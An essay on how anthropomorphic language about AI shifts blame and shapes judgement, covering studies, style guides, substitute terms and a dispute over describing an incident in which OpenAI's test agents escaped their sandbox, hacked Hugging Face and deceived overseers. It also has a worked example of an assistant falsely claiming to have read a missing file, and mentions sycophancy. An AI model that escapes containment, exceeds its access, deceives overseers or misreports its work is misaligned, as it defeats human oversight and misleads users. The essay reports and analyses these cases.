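When a bank uses software to reject a loan application, someone at the bank has chosen the software, set the threshold and agreed to act on the result. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) argues that "AI makes a decision" hides these choices because it confuses producing an output with deciding to use it. According to Brookings, such phrases now appear in legislation, headlines and advertising, and they draw attention away from developers and the organisations that use their products.

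Air Canada tried to shift blame to its chatbot in a case that a British Columbia tribunal decided in 2024. The chatbot's output to a grieving customer had wrongly stated that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after the flight. The airline refused to pay and, according to the tribunal's summary, suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay.

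Experiments show that people blame a system more when they see it as human-like. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, participants who read about an AI artist that acted on its own assigned more responsibility to the AI than those who read about a program that a human artist used as a tool. *It’s the AI’s fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) reports one correlational study and two experiments in which people who perceived a mind in an AI were more likely to blame it for moral wrongs.

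People can blame an AI more without blaming its developer less. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants who saw an AI as the main cause still tended to hold its developers causally responsible. Hou and colleagues used a stricter test in which participants had to rank the user, the developer and the AI, so the AI could move up only if another party moved down. Human-like wording made no clear difference to the rankings.

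Moral blame may also matter less than who has to pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites an earlier survey in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more. It also mentions Madeleine Elish's "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator takes too much of the blame for a failure of the whole system. A writer who names a person instead of the machine may therefore still blame the wrong person.

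The Brookings argument is strongest for laws and contracts, where it doesn't depend on readers' psychology. If a law says that "the AI" must not discriminate and names no company, it is unclear whom a regulator should fine. But the problem is the missing name rather than the human language, since "the application was rejected" uses no human terms and also leaves out who is responsible.

### Underrating what systems can do

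People can also underestimate models. Lin argues that slogans such as "just autocomplete" lead people to overlook what a model can do once it has tools, search and a way to check its results. The Association for Psychological Science, for example, warns authors that language models can produce text that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". That is true of some output, but Lin objects that the warning treats the model as only a text generator, when a system may also look up sources and verify claims. The association and the publisher SAGE also state that these systems cannot replicate "human creative and critical thinking". Lin thinks this allows only for full human understanding or none, and that editors would do better to ask how reliably a particular system performs a particular task.

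Critics of hype can make this mistake too. LaCroix and colleagues write that an "agentic" system is simply a loop that generates text and calls tools until it reaches a stopping point. This is accurate, but it describes both a system that fixes a difficult bug and one that makes no progress.

The evidence that dismissive language changes behaviour is at least as weak as the evidence that human-like language does, and in some ways weaker. Lin argues from reasoning and quoted policies, without an experiment on readers. The closest test is the video that presented language models as machines. It didn't lower people's ratings of the models' mental capacities compared with no video, and it left viewers feeling more positive about the models. But the video explained how the models work, which is very different from mocking them in a slogan.

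In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, the machine video made people less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves. This may be healthy caution, but the experimenters had made half of those answers correct, so someone who distrusted all of them would also have rejected some correct ones.

Colombatto and colleagues' results suggest one way slogans could do harm. If "just autocomplete" makes a system seem less intelligent, and people take less advice from systems that seem less intelligent, they will ignore some good advice. However, the link between perceived intelligence and taking advice is only a correlation, and none of these studies tested whether the slogan makes a system seem less intelligent.

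The harm from such a mistake depends on how accurate the advice is. In the experiment it did no harm, because participants and the supposed ChatGPT were each right about 63 per cent of the time, so either was about equally likely to be right when they disagreed. If the system were instead right 90 per cent of the time, and its errors were independent of the user's, it would be right in about 84 per cent of disagreements on yes-or-no questions, and a user who always ignored it would usually be wrong in those cases. If the system were right only 40 per cent of the time, the user would be right in most disagreements, and overtrust would be the more harmful mistake. An experiment on slogans would therefore need a system of known accuracy and a count of both the good advice people reject and the bad advice they accept.

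## How can a model's behaviour be described accurately?

Changing single words seems to have little immediate effect on how much readers trust a system, but some words are still more accurate than others. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, want writers to describe a system by what people use it for, often by naming its input and output, and to attribute actions and decisions to the people who build and use it.

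### Notice, replace, practise

In a follow-up, *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) divide the work into three steps: noticing human terms, finding alternatives, and using them until they become a habit. For the first step, they use categories from an article they wrote with P. Zukerman for the journal *First Monday*. The categories include cognition, emotion, communication, agency, human roles, and names and pronouns. The table gives some of their substitutes.

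| Category | Human term | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Cognition | Speech recognition | Automatic transcription |
| Cognition | Hallucination | Undesirable output |
| Cognition | Goal | Success condition |
| Cognition | Chatbots are good at… | Chatbots are good for… |
| Communication | Answer | Output |
| Communication | Chatbot | Conversation simulator |
| Agency | ChatGPT assisted students | The students used ChatGPT |
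| Agency | AI agent | Probabilistic, unverified software manipulator |

Emotional terms are easy to miss. Someone who writes that ChatGPT "struggles" with a task, or that they had to "coax" an answer out of it, describes it as if it had feelings. Bender and Inie offer no substitutes for such terms because they think there is nothing to describe. Instead of human roles such as "tutor" and "co-creator", they recommend talking about tools or products that people use. Glessmer (2026), who writes about university teaching, prefers "AI products" to "AI tools" as a reminder that companies sell them for profit.

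Some of the substitutes are clear improvements. "Automatic transcription" describes what the software produces. "The students used ChatGPT" presents the students as the ones acting and doesn't imply that the software helped them.

Other replacement terms lose information. "Undesirable output" could mean an invented citation, an insult or a correct answer in the wrong language. Bender and Inie argue that desirable and undesirable outputs differ only for the people who interpret them, but the "known answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku show that the system's internal activity can differ too. "Good for" can't always replace "good at". A safety tester needs to be able to report that a model is good at writing fraudulent emails, whether or not anyone has a use for that ability.

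Bender and Inie chose their substitute for "AI agent" partly to put people off, since they like that its acronym, PUSM, is "suitably gross". The word "unverified" in it would also be false of a product whose actions someone had checked. Anyone who uses the phrase therefore assumes a conclusion about the technology, which is what Bender and Inie object to in "artificial intelligence". They do invite better suggestions.

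Bender and Inie admit that their substitutes can be clunky and long, though they think it is useful for writers to stop and consider what the technology does. They also admit that product names are hard to avoid, because a writer who won't say "Claude" has to say something like "Anthropic's conversation simulator".

A writer who avoids human terms may lose a short way to predict a model's behaviour. In *Why we should anthropomorphize LLMs*, Goedecke discusses Halvar Flake's proposal to replace "misaligned values" with "generating undesirable sequences". Suppose testers find that a model praises a user's hopeless business plan. If they call the model sycophantic, they will expect it to praise bad poems too, and to abandon a correct answer when a user objects. If they say only that it "generates undesirable sequences", they have no reason to expect either. They could predict about as much from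 a longer description, such as "its output favours whatever the user seems to want", so a writer who has noticed the pattern mostly loses brevity by avoiding the human term.

### Familiar words with a stated test

Another approach is to keep the familiar word but define it operationally, by specifying what observation decides whether it applies. For example, a researcher could say that a model "knows" a fact if it answers correctly in at least 19 of 20 separate conversations, each with a different wording of the question. Someone who dislikes "knows" can still repeat the test and dispute the result. Brookings recommends more operational language in policy and says it would also help with procurement. A hospital could write a test like this into its contract with a supplier.

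A newspaper that quotes the researcher may print "the model knows" without mentioning the 19 conversations, and readers will take "knows" in its everyday sense. Operational definitions therefore work best in contracts and research papers, where the word and its definition stay in the same document.

In meetings, people need a shorter description. Gajria (2026), in *AI does not 'say.'*, suggests that clinicians replace "AI says" with "When prompted with…, the system output…" or "This is one possible response produced by…". The second phrase describes sampling well. Gajria also asks people to tell their colleagues which system and version they used and how they framed the question. With that information, which "AI says" leaves out, a colleague can try the same prompt.

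Mechanical language can also be inaccurate. Most current face-recognition systems compute a vector from each face and compare the vectors, but *On the Speculative Terminology Surrounding AI* says that software that "recognizes" a face really compares pixels with a reference set and returns the most probable match. "The software matched the photo to an entry in the database" is simpler and true of both designs.

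### What journalists are told

The Associated Press, whose stylebook many newsrooms follow, issued guidance on AI in 2023. It advises journalists to avoid gendered pronouns for AI systems and language that attributes human characteristics to them (Meir, *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*). It also reminds journalists that the people who build these systems have their own biases and aims.

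The 2026 edition of the AP Stylebook has an entry for "AI agent". Roush (2026), in *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*, reports that the entry describes systems designed to act autonomously on behalf of a person or institution, and advises writers to explain the specific use. Keeping the term, which Bender and Inie want to replace, and adding the use it leaves out seems better for a newspaper, because readers learn more from "an AI agent that books flights" than from "a probabilistic, unverified software manipulator".

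Tech Policy Press' *Anthropomorphism is breaking our ability to judge AI* describes a case in which describing a chatbot in human terms led to a factual error. A user asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, for a "heartfelt apology", and it generated one that included a sentence about xAI reviewing the matter. News coverage treated this text as a company statement about images that may have broken US law. "Grok apologised" leaves out the user's request, so readers can't tell that the text contains no news about xAI.

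In *AI needs a new vocabulary*, Davis (2026) warns journalists that human terms can also exaggerate the threat from AI. Critics had made a similar complaint a few months earlier about an essay by a popular podcaster.

### The dispute over "civilizations"

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The following month, Dwarkesh Patel retold the story in an essay based on two technical reports. He described "civilizations" of agents, a "conspiracy", and agents that sacrificed themselves for the group.

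Gizmodo's *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* reports two objections to this framing by the neuroscientist Anil Seth. It could "distract attention from the lax sandboxing and evaluation protocols", meaning OpenAI's weak isolation and testing of its agents, and it could lead people to conclude that the agents are conscious and deserve legal rights. The economist Christian Catalini added that the real problem was the race between AI companies, which rewards them for putting better models ahead of security. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, points out that OpenAI had noticed warning signs months earlier and not acted on them, which is easy to forget when reading about "rogue" agents.

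Goedecke, in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, replies that blame is a separate question. If overenthusiastic interns had hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI would be responsible, and holding it responsible would not require showing that interns are stochastic. This is correct, but Seth's first objection is that a long story about the agents could leave readers with little interest in who ran the tests, even if describing the agents in human terms excuses nobody. Nobody has measured whether Patel's essay had this effect.

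Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, agrees with the critics about accountability but thinks the metaphor helped non-specialists understand an incident that should worry them. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, published before Patel's essay, argues that companies are responsible for their models and do not fully control them. It criticises people who argue about definitions because they often never get to this lack of full control.

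Goedecke answers Seth's other objection by arguing that "the agent wanted X" means only that the agent behaved as a conscious human who wanted X would. People say that Amazon "wants" something without thinking that the company has feelings. Some of Patel's phrases are harder to defend this way. "Collaboration" describes what the agents did, but calling them "brave comrades" invites readers to admire them.

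Patel answered the critics in an addendum. Readers could call the agents "programs" if they preferred, but they should be just as worried about losing control of them. Patel also wrote that the behaviour was "impossible to make sense of without these concepts", meaning intention, motivation and collaboration. (Olson's column quotes this with "difficult" instead of "impossible", which is easier to defend.)

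"Impossible" is too strong, because *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?* described the agents without those concepts. Newport, the computer scientist who wrote it, called them "prompt loops", programs that repeatedly prompt a model for the next action and carry it out. This plain vocabulary did not prevent a factual mistake. The post first gave the impression that a few loops had each created their own helpers, as coding tools do, and Newport later added a correction explaining that OpenAI had run many hundreds of loops independently.

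The critics also found human terms hard to avoid. Olson begins the column by stating that the agents "deceived their human overseers", and prefers an explanation that includes "extreme persistence". Persistence is a human trait too, and the word is useful here because it lets readers predict that an agent will keep trying when a task seems impossible. Olson admits to being one of many who need to be more careful.

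Goedecke claims that thinking of the agents as broadly human-like explains their cooperation and hierarchy, whereas thinking of them as programs requires a new theory for each behaviour. But Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote an outside investigation of the incident, told Patel in an interview that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate. Anyone who knew this could have expected some cooperation without comparing the agents to people.

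Cotra still thinks it would be silly not to speak of motives and goals. Pre-training teaches a model human concepts, and reinforcement learning teaches it to pursue goals creatively. Bender and Inie's term "success condition" is not a substitute for "goal", because a success condition is part of the grading software, while a goal is a tendency that the model brings from its training to new situations. For example, a model earns no reward during a test but still tries to get a high score, probably because developers would discard a model that stopped trying whenever training ended.

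Cotra and Patel also agreed that the comparison with people can fail. Developers could train a group of agents for a shared reward, which might make the agents far more cooperative than people are. Patel compared such a group to an ant colony. Someone who expected human-like rivalry among these agents would underestimate what they could do together.

The investigators saw early on that the agents had names and discussed "holds" and "vetoes", but they couldn't tell how much of this was play-acting. They then compared the messages with the agents' actions, and could trace how one agent proposed a project, others worked on it, and others used the results. This is much better evidence of coordination than dramatic quotations from a chain of thought, which may not show what led to an action.

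Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi suggest a third description. *Agentic AI is myth set in motion* (Farrell 2026) describes AI as "neither god nor mechanical bird" but a technological version of the Homeric songs that inspired Alexander the Great. *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture* (Shalizi and Farrell 2026) contrasts this with Patel's essay, which compared two of the agents to Alexander and his father, Philip. The idea helps explain why agents' messages can sound like a war story, since models learn from written culture. But that culture contains stories of both loyalty and betrayal, and the description doesn't predict which an agent will follow.

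### One sentence rewritten

Suppose a user asks an assistant system to summarise notes.txt, a file that does not exist. The reply begins "I've read notes.txt" and continues with a summary. The user complains that "the model thought the file existed and lied about reading it". The complaint contains several claims, and each needs different evidence.

A description limited to the model's output could read, "The reply stated that the assistant had read notes.txt, but the log contains no attempt to open it, and no such file existed." A reader can check this against the conversation, the log and a list of the user's files. The description doesn't cover why the model produced the claim or how often it would do so again, though running the same request a hundred times would give an estimate of the frequency.

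A version based on internal evidence might read, "While the model wrote the reply, its internal activity encoded that the file existed and that nothing had opened it." This is only one of the things "thought" could mean. The evidence has to come from probes that also work on other files and wordings. Experimenters would then have to alter the state encoding that the file was unopened and check whether the model's claim to have read it changed too. If they found no such state, "lied" would be wrong and "made up" would be closer. Few people could support this version at present, since Cooney and colleagues' detectors did poorly on models trained to lie unless the detectors read the chain of thought. Even strong evidence of this kind would not show how the model behaves in other conversations or whether the encoded state counts as a belief. A writer could avoid deciding whether it is a belief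 by calling it a quasi-belief, if the model's behaviour also fitted that interpretation.

A description of the character would be that the model wrote the Assistant as someone who bluffs about having done the reading. This predicts that the Assistant will also claim to have run tests or checked sources when it hasn't. To support this description, testers need many conversations with different tasks. They could tell the model in half of them that the user can see the log. If the Assistant is bluffing rather than losing track of what it has done, it should make fewer false claims in that half. This description leaves out the computation, and it could mislead if the cause was a faulty tool that reported success.

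A version about people might be: "The company sold an assistant without testing whether its reports matched its log, and the user passed on the summary without looking for the file." The evidence would be the company's test records, the hidden instructions, and what the product showed the user. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, would probably favour this version, since they want every discussion to make clear that these systems are "products—not people". But this version doesn't explain what went wrong in the model or help predict the next error. It may also blame the user for a fault that only the company could fix.

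A reporter would do best to use the description of the output and name the company, because both are easy to verify. An engineer deciding what to test next would get more from the description of the character.

### Four questions about a term

Each rewritten version clarifies something the user's complaint left unclear. The same four questions apply to other terms, including terms meant to replace human ones.

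| Term | Which entity does it describe? | What does it predict? | What finding would withdraw it? | Whom does it leave unmentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lied" about reading a file | The Assistant, or the model if there is internal evidence | More false reports when the user can't check | No sign, in behaviour or internal activity, that the model registered not opening the file | The company that tested and sold the product |
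| "Sycophantic" | The Assistant | Praise for weak work and agreement with users' mistakes | Equally harsh reviews whether or not the user wrote the work | The developers who rewarded pleasing answers |
| "Civilization" | A group of agents | Shared projects that later agents continue | Messages that have no effect on what agents do | The staff who designed and ran the tests |
| "Probabilistic, unverified software manipulator" | The assistant system | Errors, but not which ones | Reliable checks on its actions | Whoever gave it access to the software |

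A term that predicts nothing may still express an attitude, as "brave" does in Patel's essay, but no finding about the agents' behaviour could show that the term was wrong. Words for companies can also leave people out. Olson objects to calling AI developers "labs" because the word suggests scientific institutions and omits the shareholders who expect a profit.
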